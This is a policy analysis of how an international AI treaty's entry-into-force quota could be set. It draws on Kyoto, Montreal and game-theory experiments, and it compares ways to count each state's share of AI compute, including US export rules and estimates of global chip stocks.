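Kyoto met its emissions threshold without the United States, which had the largest share of the counted emissions, at 36%. This was possible because the quota allowed states with up to 45% of those emissions to stay out. The same quota applied to compute would give the United States a veto, because its share of compute is above 45%.

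Montreal was an easier test of the method than Kyoto because no major consumer refused to ratify. The United States, Japan, the Soviet Union and the whole EEC had all ratified before the deadline. Montreal's quota was higher than Kyoto's, but the treaty took almost six years less to enter into force. This suggests that the size of a quota is a weaker predictor of delay than whether the largest states want the treaty, although the two quotas used different denominators.

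The Montreal Protocol reached its threshold and took effect before its parties had agreed on a procedure for dealing with violations. The treaty left that to their first meeting, in Helsinki in May 1989. Montreal and its parent treaty nevertheless became the first two treaties in United Nations history that every state had ratified, according to the ADST, an American association for diplomatic history.

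Kyoto's record is harder to interpret. Canada's ratification in 2002 added 3.3 percentage points to the total, but Canada withdrew in December 2012. The UNFCCC found that emissions in the Annex I countries that had never been communist rose by 2.1% between 1990 and 2009. That group includes the United States, which never ratified, so the figure does not show how ratifying states performed. Emissions fell in the formerly communist countries, but much of that fall came from economic restructuring in the 1990s, before the protocol was in force, so it is not good evidence of compliance efforts.

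## How large a share of compute must be inside the treaty?

An AI treaty that sets safety standards could do some good if it covered little more than half of the world's AI compute. A ban on training runs as large as the biggest known one would need to cover more than 99%, because less than 1% of the world's chips are enough for one such run. The threshold also affects whether governments are willing to ratify at all, and a lower share may be enough to make them willing.

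### Why a minimum makes ratifying safer

No higher authority can force a state to join a treaty or keep to it, so a treaty lasts only if its members gain from staying in. Barrett (1994) studied two models of self-enforcing environmental treaties. In both, when many countries shared the resource, a treaty could achieve little more than the countries would without one. *A Theory of International Co-operation* (Barrett 1998) found that how many countries can cooperate depends on the problem, with three being too many for some problems and 200 few enough for others. So although few states have much compute, their small number does not guarantee that they would cooperate.

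A four-player game shows where the difficulty comes from. In *Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods*, Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt (2012) gave each player 20 points to keep or contribute to a common fund. Each point in the fund returns 0.4 points to every player, including those who contributed nothing. If each player contributes either all 20 points or none, the results are as follows.

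| Players who pay in | Each payer ends with | Each non-payer ends with |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 |
| 3 | 24 | 44 |
| 4 | 32 | – |

A player who contributes ends up 12 points worse off than if they had kept the money, whatever the others do. Selfish players therefore contribute nothing and end with 20 points each, although each could have had 32 if everyone had contributed. In an AI treaty, contributing would correspond to limiting one's own developers, and the payout would correspond to the lower risk for everyone.

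Now suppose that joining is a binding promise to pay in all 20 points, but only if all four players join. An early joiner risks nothing, because the promise lapses if anyone refuses. Once three have joined, the fourth gets 32 points by joining and 20 by refusing. Economists call this a minimum participation rule. *Reaching for the Threshold* (2025) describes such rules as a response to uncertainty about whether other states will cooperate.

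The rule does not guarantee a treaty. If two or more players stay out, one more signature achieves nothing, so everyone may stay out. But this is now a coordination problem, because each player only has to expect the others to join and is no longer tempted to cheat them. States find it relatively easy to coordinate and much harder to enforce cooperation, according to *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021), Ruhr University Bochum lecture slides on a later paper by Barrett.

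A minimum of three works less well, because the rule gives a member a reason to stay only if the treaty would fail without that member. The third player to join gets 24 points instead of 20, but the fourth gets 44 by staying out and only 32 by joining. In theory, either exactly three players join or nobody does, and each would prefer to be the one left out. A minimum of two would not work at all, since two members would end up with 16 points each, less than they started with.

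Governments, including those that plan to stay out, also have to agree on the minimum. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, 2009) models countries that set it by unanimous vote before deciding whether to join. In an earlier version, Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2003) found that some countries then form a treaty, held together by the minimum, while others stay out. This result helps explain why governments that do not intend to sign often support such a rule. In the four-player game, a player who expects to stay out gets 44 points if the other three form a treaty and 20 if they do not.

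Real countries are also unequal. *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries* (Weikard, Wangler and Freytag, 2015) finds that requiring everyone to join would be efficient, but that bargaining power can let at least one country free ride. The four-player game has the same conflict. Four members earn 128 points in total, while three members and an outsider earn 116, but the outsider earns 12 points more than it would as a member. A state with a lot of compute could have a similar reason to argue for a low quota. The quota in a treaty may therefore reflect who had bargaining power more than how much coverage the treaty needs.

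### What players did in the laboratory

Gerber and colleagues tested this game on 196 students at the University of Hamburg in 2011. The students played ten rounds in fixed, anonymous groups of four. Some groups needed all four members to join and others needed three. The rest first tried for four and, if that failed, could try again with a minimum of three.

| Minimum | Rounds in which all four joined | Rounds in which exactly three joined | Agreement reached | Average payment, out of 20 |
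|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 57% | – | 57% | 13.6 |
| Three | 9% | 35% | 44% | 9.3 |
| Four, then three | 35% | 18% | 53% | 12.4 |

Lowering the minimum to three did not significantly change how often groups agreed, but players paid in significantly less than under either of the other rules. When three players formed an agreement, the fourth paid in only 2.5 points on average.

Students were much less willing to join when they could hope to be the one who stayed out. If they had all decided independently, the results would mean that each student joined about 87% of the time under the minimum of four and 58% under the minimum of three. Resentment may also have contributed. Under the minimum of three, students were less likely to join after a round in which exactly three had joined. Players in a similar experiment often blocked profitable agreements on purpose when the rule allowed free riding.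 The American Senate's objection to a climate treaty without binding targets for developing countries suggests that governments can react the same way.

Unanimity seems unlikely to be the best rule for a large treaty, although Gerber and colleagues conclude that it is the most effective and expect their basic findings to hold in more complex settings. In their experiment, unanimity failed in 43% of rounds, even with only four identical players who all stood to gain. If ten players each joined 87% of the time, all ten would join only about a quarter of the time. The students in the experiment could also try again within minutes, whereas a failed treaty might delay agreement by years.

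A weighted quota might keep some of the advantage of unanimity, because it can make the few states with the most compute indispensable while leaving the others free to stay out.

### A coverage threshold for developers

A model posted online in August 2026 applies similar reasoning to AI developers instead of states. A developer that stays outside an agreement gets zero. One that joins and follows the rules gets

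$$V_0 + \Delta V \cdot c - C - p \cdot F$$

Here *c* is the coverage, meaning the share of relevant frontier AI capacity that is both inside the agreement and credibly verified. *V*₀ is the value of membership at zero coverage, and Δ*V* is the extra value at full coverage. *C* is the cost of following the rules. *F* is the loss from a sanction, such as a fine or a lost licence, and *p* is the probability that an honest developer suffers it by mistake. Joining pays only if coverage exceeds

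$$c^* = \frac{C + p \cdot F - V_0}{\Delta V}$$

In the model's example, *V*₀ is 0, Δ*V* is 0.80, *C* is 0.20, *p* is 0.06 and *F* is 1.46. The threshold is (0.20 + 0.0876) / 0.80, or about 0.36. A developer would want to join only if it expected the agreement to cover more than about 36% of frontier capacity.

These inputs are illustrative, so 36% is not an estimate of the right quota. If full coverage were worth only half as much, with Δ*V* at 0.40, the threshold would double to 72%. But the formula suggests how a quota could reassure developers. If the agreement took effect only at or above *c*\*, no developer would have to follow the rules while doing so left it worse off.

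Applying this to a treaty takes some care because states, not developers, ratify treaties. One state's ratification could bring in several developers at once, whether or not each of them would gain from joining. The model also counts only verified capacity, while a ratification clause would probably have to count all of a ratifying state's compute, since inspections would not yet have begun.

A bigger weakness is the assumption that the outsider always gets zero. In the four-player game, the outsider's result rises from 20 to 44 points as the other three join. An AI developer outside a treaty might gain similarly, for example by winning customers from rivals that accepted limits. If staying outside were worth 0.40 at full coverage, and proportionally less below that, the threshold would again be 72%. If it were worth 0.80 or more at full coverage, joining would not be worthwhile at any level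 of coverage, and a quota alone could not fix that.

### Why emissions are a poor guide

A climate treaty with partial coverage can bring partial benefits, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does much the same harm whoever emits it. If a treaty covered 55% of world emissions and its members cut theirs by a tenth, the world total would fall by 5.5%, provided that outsiders did not emit more in response. A ban on dangerous AI might be more like a campaign to eradicate a disease, which fails if the disease survives in one country. One project outside the treaty might be enough to cause the harm the ban was meant to prevent.

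The scale of a single project is easy to work out. The largest known training run is that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. Suppose that a developer outside the treaty wants to repeat it in 90 days, and that its chips average 40% of their peak speed. An H100 at that rate performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP in 90 days, so the developer needs

$$\frac{5 \times 10^{26}}{3.1 \times 10^{21}} \approx 160{,}000 \text{ H100-equivalents}$$

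This assumes 16-bit precision. At 8-bit precision an H100 is about twice as fast, so half as many chips might do.

Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that compute capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year, and the news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) dates that year from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. Sales up to mid-2025 came to roughly 12 million H100-equivalents, so the total in mid-2026 was probably about 31 million (12 million multiplied by 2.6, not an Epoch estimate).

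The table below shows how much compute would remain outside the treaty if ratifying states only just met the quota. It also shows how many 90-day training runs the size of Grok 4's that compute could support at once.

| Quota | Left outside, of 20 million | Runs at once | Left outside, of 31 million | Runs at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 9.0 million | 56 | 14.0 million | 87 |
| 67% | 6.6 million | 41 | 10.2 million | 64 |
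| 90% | 2.0 million | 12 | 3.1 million | 19 |

Even the smallest of these amounts is more than any leading AI developer was using in December 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents that month, and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI together used about 6.1 million. With a quota of 67%, the outsiders could have had more compute than all five combined.

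The stock estimates are uncertain, but not by enough to change this conclusion. Some of the chips sold by the end of 2025 were not yet running. Epoch AI puts the operational total at about 12 million, assuming installation takes two quarters. A 90% quota would then leave out 1.2 million, still enough for seven runs.

A fixed percentage also leaves out more chips every year. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* reports that the world is on course for about 200 million AI chips by the end of 2028. If those are H100-equivalents, the 10% outside a 90% quota would equal all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025.

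### What quota would a ban need?

Suppose that a run becomes dangerous at a size that takes *N* chips, and that the world has *S* chips. To keep outsiders from having enough, even if they pooled everything, the quota would have to satisfy

$$q > 1 - \frac{N}{S}$$

With 20 million chips in the world, the treaty would have to cover 99.2% of compute to prevent a 90-day training run the size of Grok 4's. It would have to cover 92% to prevent a run ten times as large, which needs about 1.6 million chips, but only 19% to prevent one a hundred times as large. A run at the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in Miotti's draft and in Scher and colleagues' proposed agreement would need only about 325 chips, so hardly any compute could remain outside the treaty.

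So a high quota could still be useful if the danger lay well beyond Grok 4's scale. It would limit how large a run the outsiders could attempt, even if it did not stop them from matching past runs. But nobody knows where the danger begins, and developers are quickly moving to larger runs. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes less than a year and a half.

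Better methods would also weaken the limit. Suppose that the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third in a year, in line with the trend Scher and colleagues cite, while the world's stock of chips grows to 2.6 times its size. A capability that at first took 1.6 million of 20 million chips would then take about 540,000 of 52 million. The quota needed to keep it out of reach would rise from 92% to 99%.

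### When a lower share might be enough

The compute outside the treaty would probably be divided among rival states and companies, although these calculations treat it as one pool. If forty states each had 50,000 H100-equivalents, they would have 2 million in total, but each alone would need about 290 days to repeat the Grok 4 run. Many of the chips would also be in use for other work. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced frontier developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

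This is reassuring only if no single country outside the treaty has much compute. The data centre that Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle has about 700,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI, enough to repeat the run in three weeks. The compute at the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, also according to Epoch AI. All three quotas in the table would require the United States to ratify, but nearly all the compute left outside a 90% quota could belong to China, which has about 10% of the world's total.

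Members might also be able to limit outsiders' supply of chips. Chips designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei provide the large majority of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI, and all of these companies except Huawei are American. Members might control other bottlenecks in production too. In 2025 these were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins a chip's components together, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

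Suppose a 90% quota left 2 million H100-equivalents outside the treaty and members then stopped all sales to outsiders. If the world total grew to 2.6 times its size in the next year, the outsiders' share would fall from 10% to under 4%. They would still have those chips, though, and AI hardware generally lasts for several years. Supply controls could keep outsiders from doing much larger runs, but would not stop runs that their existing chips can support. The controls would also work less well against China, which has Huawei as a domestic supplier.

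The threat of losing access to chips could persuade some states to join. In the four-player game, suppose an outsider loses 15 points once the other three have formed an agreement. It would then get 29 points by staying out instead of 44, so it would do better to join and get 32. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, find that linking trade to a global public good in this way creates, at best, a coordination game. States would still need to expect enough others to join, so a minimum participation rule would remain useful.

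The share of compute needed probably depends most on what the treaty requires of its members. In *Flexible Integration*, a theoretical paper motivated by the European Union, Harstad finds that flexible cooperation works better when members differ a lot and their choices have little effect on each other. Common safety standards may come closer to the second condition than a ban does, because each developer that adopts them becomes somewhat safer even if others refuse.

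As a hypothetical example, suppose ten developers each have a 2% chance of a serious accident in a year, and safety standards reduce this to 0.5%. With no standards, the chance of at least one accident is about 18%. It falls to 12% if five developers adopt the standards, 6% if nine do, and 5% if all ten do. Covering half the developers gives about half the benefit, much as it would with emissions. But the example assumes the developers are equally risky. If most of the risk came from one developer that stayed outside, covering the other nine would achieve little.

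## What should be counted to give each state its weight?

An AI chip can be located in one country, owned by a company from another and used by a developer from a third, so the treaty has to specify which state's weight the chip counts toward. For a ban on large training runs, the best basis is probably the chips on each state's territory, because the host government can inspect a site and switch it off. For common safety standards, the best basis is probably the compute that each state's developers use, wherever the chips are.

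The table defines seven quantities precisely enough to calculate. In each case, a state's weight is its amount divided by the total for all states.

| Quantity | One state's amount |
|---|---|
| Chips on its territory | H100-equivalents in working data centres within its borders on the reference date |
| Chips its firms own | H100-equivalents, anywhere, that belong to companies whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there |
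| Compute its developers use | H100-equivalent hours that developers with headquarters there used in the reference year, on their own or rented chips |
| Large training runs | Total FLOP of the runs above a set size that its developers completed in the reference year |
| Largest cluster | H100-equivalents in the largest group of chips on its territory that can work on one job |
| Data-centre power | Megawatts available to AI data centres within its borders |
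| Frontier developers | Number of developers with headquarters there that trained a model above a set size in the reference year |

A state gains from a large weight whether or not it likes the treaty. A larger weight brings the total closer to the quota if the state ratifies, and makes the quota harder for the others to reach if it stays out. So most states would want to overstate their compute. A state that expected to join might still understate it, so that it would have less to open to inspectors later. If a state with 20 of the world's 100 units of compute hides 10 of them, the other states' share rises from 80% to 89%, and they could meet a quota of 85% without it.

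### One data centre, three attributions

Suppose an American company owns a data centre in the United Arab Emirates with 100,000 H100-equivalents and rents all of it to a French developer. If the world has 20 million H100-equivalents, the site accounts for 0.5% of the total. The treaty's quota is 90%, and the states that have ratified, including the United States, hold 89.7% without counting this site. France and the Emirates have not ratified.

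| What the treaty counts | Who gets the 0.5% | Ratifying states' total | Quota met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | United Arab Emirates | 89.7% | No |
| Ownership | United States | 90.2% | Yes |
| Use | France | 89.7% | No |

Each government has a different kind of control over the site. The Emirates can send in inspectors or cut the power. The United States can order the owner to end the contract. France can forbid its developer to carry out a training run, although the developer might then move abroad.

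A sensible clause would count chips toward the weight of a state whose treaty duties cover them. If American duties stopped at the American border, the ownership rule in this example would bring the treaty into force by counting chips that the treaty did not cover.

Many data centres have several customers. If the French developer used 60% of the site and Emirati firms used the rest, a proportional rule would give France 0.3% and the Emirates 0.2%. The treaty could instead count the whole site towards the country whose firms use most of it. That needs less data, but the full 0.5% would move from France to the Emirates if the French share fell from 51% to 49%.

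### Territory, ownership and chip supply

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) splits the question of who controls AI compute into three levels: how much of it is on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the companies that supply the chips. The study covers nine cloud providers with about 70% of the world market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, which appears to cover the same study, reports 225 cloud regions, or clusters of large data centres. The 132 regions with AI chips were in 33 countries, 24 of which had chips for training.

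Most states would therefore have no weight if only public cloud counted. But a census of public cloud leaves out the data centres that developers build for themselves, such as xAI's Colossus, so it could not be the only source of the weights.

Territory is the simplest level to define. One precedent is the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, an export rule that the US Bureau of Industry and Security issued in January 2025. According to Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025), the rule put dozens of countries, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, under national caps on the combined speed of their AI chips. The caps did not cover some approved operators. The US government rescinded the rule without ever enforcing it, so nobody knows how well the count would have worked.

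A territorial count favours countries that host foreign companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all run or have announced cloud regions in Indonesia, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026). Indonesia would get the weight of those chips although it neither owns nor supplies them. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) cites research finding that judging sovereignty by location can overestimate control. This objection is weaker for a training ban, because the host does not need to own a data centre to close it.

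Chips are heavy and expensive to move, which limits cheating. A state could still inflate its count by filling a warehouse with old chips or borrowing chips for the reference date. Counting only working chips and averaging the count over several dates would make both tricks less useful.

Counting compute by owner reflects a company's power over its sites abroad and some of its home government's power over them. The United States and China have laws that make their companies hand over data on government request, wherever the data are stored. This count would favour the home countries of the large cloud companies.

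The January 2025 rule also counted chips by owner. Certain companies could place no more than 25% of their AI computing power outside a list of countries. That percentage was calculated from all the advanced chips belonging to the company, its parents and its subsidiaries, according to the text on CustomsMobile, a site that reproduces American regulations. Counting the whole corporate group stops a company from changing its total by passing chips to a subsidiary.

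Counting chips by the nationality of the corporate group that owns them does not deal with chips that leave the group. A company could sell its chips to an investment fund in another country and lease them back without moving any machines. Joint ventures raise a similar problem, and dividing their chips by shareholding seems the obvious answer. Headquarters are a better test of nationality than place of registration. ByteDance, for example, runs its business from Beijing, but its parent company is registered in the Cayman Islands.

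Chip supply is a poor basis for weights. American companies designed most of the world's AI chips, so the United States would receive most of the weight, including the weight for chips in data centres in China that it cannot switch off. American control over new chip supplies is a reason to want the United States in the treaty, but the other counts already give it a large weight.

### Compute that developers use

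None of the three levels accounts for who rents the chips. A count based on use would, and it could work like the Montreal Protocol's definition of consumption. A state's count would be the capacity within its borders, plus what its companies rent abroad, minus what foreigners rent within its borders. If a state has 100,000 H100-equivalents at home, its companies rent 50,000 abroad, and foreigners rent 30,000 of those at home, its count would be 120,000.

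This count favours states with strong developers and few data centres. It is also the hardest to check, because often only the provider and the customer know who used the chips. A cloud company may rent to a reseller, which rents to a developer, which runs a model for a bank. A clause would have to define which of these counts as the user. Choosing the organisation that trains or runs the model seems reasonable, since safety rules would mostly apply to it. But a developer could still rent through a shell company in a friendly state.

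Chinese companies use AI chips located in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of AI chips after the United States restricted chip sales to China, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Data centres there rented computing power to companies in China. The analyst Dylan Patel said in a January 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, that ByteDance was also a top customer of Oracle and Google. A territorial count would credit these chips to Malaysia or the United States, while a count based on use would credit them to China.

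### The American rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, used to treat renting out computing power as a service outside its rules, because the customer received no chip. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the bureau's advice to that effect. The bureau changed course on 15 November 2026, when its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule to stop companies from getting around chip controls through data centres in third countries. The rule took effect four days later.

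The official text is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). An exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to an overseas data centre that will give a "significant volume" of computing power, directly or indirectly, to a company headquartered in Macau or in a country on an American arms-embargo list that includes China. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places.

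The rule also covers chips that have already arrived. A data centre that later starts renting significant volumes to such companies needs a licence when it does so. A data centre that was already renting to them at that scale has 90 days to get a licence. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop, are exempt.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 at 16 bits,

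$$990 \times 16 \approx 15{,}800$$

At 8 bits, the speed doubles and the bit length halves, so the TPP stays the same. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, close to the 750 that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes from TechCrunch. At half their peak speed, 760 H100s would take about a month to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues.

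An operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing the chips between sites. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, linked data centres count together if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. So one regulation combines location, ownership and use. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports a further requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved entities, but the bureau's summary lists only the other five countries. In the Gulf example, a Chinese tenant would trigger the test on users because the site has more than 130 times the threshold, but the French tenant would not.

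For a treaty, the most useful part of the rule is its test of where the ultimate parent is headquartered, which makes it harder for a company to change nationality by opening a subsidiary. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule also applies beyond the direct customer, to firms that train or provide models for Chinese companies. But the rule would not produce a national total, because an operator has to find out whether it is over the threshold, and the answer is the same for 1,000 H100s as for 100,000.

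The rule's history also shows the risk of vague wording. A 2023 American rule already restricted chips "for an entity" based in China. The bureau now says that this always covered a data centre if a Chinese company had remote use of more than 50% of its computing power. Morrison Foerster calls some of the bureau's claims about earlier deployments contestable, and many companies had thought renting was legal. If a treaty left "use" equally vague, states could argue for years about whether it was in force.

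A more basic problem with basing weights on use is that one state can lower another's weight. If the American rule works, Chinese developers will rent less compute abroad, and China's weight will fall. Its weight by territory would not change, because the rule leaves the chips in China where they are.

### Training runs, clusters and power

Counting only large training runs comes closest to what a ban would prohibit, but one run can outweigh all the others. Grok 4 took about 125 times as much compute as DeepSeek-R1. If they were the only large runs in a year, the United States would have 99.2% of the weight and China 0.8%. A cutoff of 10²⁶ operations would leave China with no weight. The January 2025 American rule used that cutoff for its controls on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions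 Aim to Protect AI*.

Developers could also divide their work into smaller runs to stay below the line. Two runs of 6 × 10²³ FLOP would not count under a line of 10²⁴ FLOP, although their total exceeds it. A state that wanted more weight could encourage its developers to train a very large model before the reference year ended, and the treaty would reward this even though its purpose is safety.

The largest single cluster is a better guide to what a state could do next. But if one state has ten clusters of 700,000 H100-equivalents and another has one, both get the same weight. This favours a small state with one enormous site. The measure also depends heavily on what counts as a cluster. Under the November rule's definition of linked data centres, a cloud company that balances work across a whole country might have only one cluster. That definition suits an export control, which is meant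 to catch as much as possible, but a treaty would need a stricter one, such as the largest group of chips that has completed a training run together.

Outsiders can often estimate a site's power supply from its substations and cooling equipment without seeing the chips, but converting megawatts into compute is difficult. Colossus drew about 1.5 kilowatts per chip in March 2025. Patel said Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years. That would power about two million chips at the Colossus rate, but much of the capacity may serve ordinary computing.

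Counting power also favours states with inefficient chips. If two states each have a million H100-equivalents, but one state's chips need twice as much electricity, that state gets two thirds of their combined weight. A state could also raise its total by approving large grid connections that its data centres hardly use. Power is more useful as a check on a declared number of chips. Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose both their chip imports and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

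### Counting developers

A count of frontier developers is easy to understand. The treaty could require, for example, that ratifying states host six of the ten leading developers, but it is hard to decide which developers are leading.

A fixed FLOP threshold would include more firms each year as training runs grow. A relative threshold, such as a tenth of the largest known run, would keep the list of qualifying developers short. If Grok 4's run is the largest, that threshold would be 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But a developer could drop off the list because a competitor had trained something bigger. The threshold would also exclude DeepSeek-R1, which used less than a tenth of that compute, even though many people saw it as a serious rival to American models. Ranking models by test results would handle such cases better, but states would have to agree on the tests, and developers can train models to do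 well on them.

A firm's nationality can also depend on the definition used. Google DeepMind would count for the United Kingdom by its headquarters in London, but for the United States by its ultimate parent in California. The ultimate parent seems the better choice because it controls the budget and using it would be consistent with the ownership count. If a developer moved its headquarters abroad, all of its weight would move too, even if its chips and most of its staff stayed behind.

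Mergers can be just as disruptive. Suppose five of the eight leading developers are American. The United States has 62.5% of the weight and could meet a 60% quota alone. If two of the American firms merge, it has four out of seven developers, or 57%, and can no longer meet the quota alone, although the amount of compute in the country has not changed. A company could also split its research arm in two and give its home state an extra developer.

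Counting developers gives coarse weights even if none of them moves or merges. With seven developers, each accounts for about 14% of the weight, so quotas of 60% and 70% both require five. A count also treats small and large developers alike. OpenAI would have 20% of the weight in a count of the five best-resourced developers at the end of 2025, but it used about 28% of their compute. Weighting developers by compute would fix this, but it would require measuring the compute they use, which is difficult.

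### What operations per second leave out

Any count of chips also needs a unit. TPP and H100-equivalents both measure how fast a chip can do arithmetic, which is only part of what makes it useful. Nvidia's H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100, but has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80 and can read from that memory about 1.4 times as fast.

When a model is answering questions, memory speed can matter more than arithmetic speed. For each word fragment a typical language model writes, the chip has to read all the model's parameters, the numbers set in training. A model with 70 billion parameters of one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes. An H100 chip reads about 3,350 gigabytes a second, so it can read the whole model about 48 times a second, while an H200 can read it about 69 times. The arithmetic alone would allow roughly 14,000 word fragments a second. With one user, the chip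 therefore spends almost all its time waiting for memory. Serving many users at once narrows the gap, because each reading of the parameters can serve all of them.

Training a large model also depends on the network, because thousands of chips have to exchange results continually. A thousand H100s in one well-connected building can train a model together, but spread over a thousand offices they would be nearly useless for that, despite having the same total TPP. Teams also differ in how efficiently they use their chips. A team that keeps its chips at 50% of peak speed gets a quarter more work from them than one that manages 40%.

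American regulators have tried to account for some of this. Their October 2022 controls depended partly on the speed of the connections between chips, and Nvidia responded with the A800, a version for China with slower connections. In 2023 the regulators replaced that test with performance density, which relates a chip's processing performance to its size, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. In December 2024 they extended the controls, which had focused on processors, to high-bandwidth memory, according to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*.

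A treaty probably does not need to follow them that far. Companies design chips around export limits because their sales depend on those limits. A small error in the unit would matter less to a national total, and it would partly cancel out between states with similar chips. The number of chips is so uncertain that a more elaborate unit would add little. The simplest choice is an annex that lists chip models with a fixed value for each and gives a TPP formula for new ones. The values are then easy to add up, and American export licences already use the same method, according to CustomsMobile.

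### Separating training from inference

The count could leave out chips that only run finished models (inference), because a ban concerns training. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) sorts countries in a similar way. "Compute North" countries host public cloud chips suited to developing AI, "Compute South" countries host chips more suited to running it, and "Compute Desert" countries host none. These categories depend on what the chips are suited to, which is easier to establish than how they are being used.

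The same H100 chip can serve customers in the morning and train a model in the afternoon. Training also now includes a lot of inference. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers to a problem, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the model towards the better ones. Writing those answers is much the same work as answering a customer. Some developers also have existing models write text to train new ones on.

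Scher and colleagues would have inspectors determine whether chips are running existing models or training new ones. But before the treaty was in force, a government could label its chips however it liked, so it would be safer to count all AI chips. This would give weight to states whose chips mostly run existing models for customers, but those states could switch many of those chips to training.

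### A training ban and a standards treaty

The choice of quantity should follow from what the treaty asks governments to do.

| Quantity | For a ban on large training runs | For safety standards |
|---|---|---|
| Chips on territory | Covers the places where a run could happen | Gives weight to hosts that may have little say over foreign developers |
| Chips that firms own | Fits if members must control their companies' sites abroad | Puts cloud companies ahead of the developers that rent from them |
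| Compute that developers use | Leaves out idle chips that could do a run | Fits best, since developers would have to meet the standards |
| Large training runs | Measures past runs, not the capacity for new ones | Leaves out developers whose models fall below the line |
| Largest cluster | Shows which states could do a very large run, but ignores their other sites | Has little to do with how carefully developers work |
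| Data-centre power | Could stand in for chips where there is no reliable count | Has the same problem as territory |
| Frontier developers | Leaves out states that host large data centres for others | Easy to follow, but very sensitive to who is on the list |

Under a ban based on territory, a developer from a member state could still rent chips in a country that had not ratified and do the banned run there. The treaty would need to forbid that as well. Miotti's draft might do so through its ban on developing such systems, depending on how courts read it.

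A treaty could also set two conditions, as the cocoa agreement did for exporters and importers. Ratifying states might have to host 90% of the world's chips and be home to developers that use 90% of its compute. If they hosted 92% but their developers used only 88%, the treaty would not yet take effect. The second condition would guard against a treaty that covered the data centres but not the companies using them. It would also let more states block the treaty, because a state that could not block it under one count might be able to under the other. For a first agreement, a single count of chips by territory seems easier to negotiate, with the duties on companies abroad written into the treaty itself.

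## How much AI compute does each state hold?

The United States has about 72% of the world's AI compute and China about 10%, according to the best current estimate of where the chips are. The true shares could plausibly be 65% to 80% for the United States and 6% to 15% for China. Data this rough can usually show whether a treaty has passed a quota of 55%, because that depends mainly on whether the United States has ratified. In several likely cases, the data could not show whether a treaty has passed a quota of 67% or 90%.

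Most of the public figures come from one research institute, Epoch AI, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks.

### Estimates from chip sales

Nvidia reports its revenue but does not consistently break it down by chip. Epoch AI therefore uses Nvidia's comments to investors to split each quarter's revenue among chip models, then divides each share by the model's estimated price. Revenue of $10 billion would imply 400,000 chips at $25,000 each, but about 333,000 at $30,000. The sales database also covers Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, but not other designers, such as Huawei's Chinese competitors. This method gives the totals used so far, which are about 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 and, by extrapolation, about 31 million by mid-2026.

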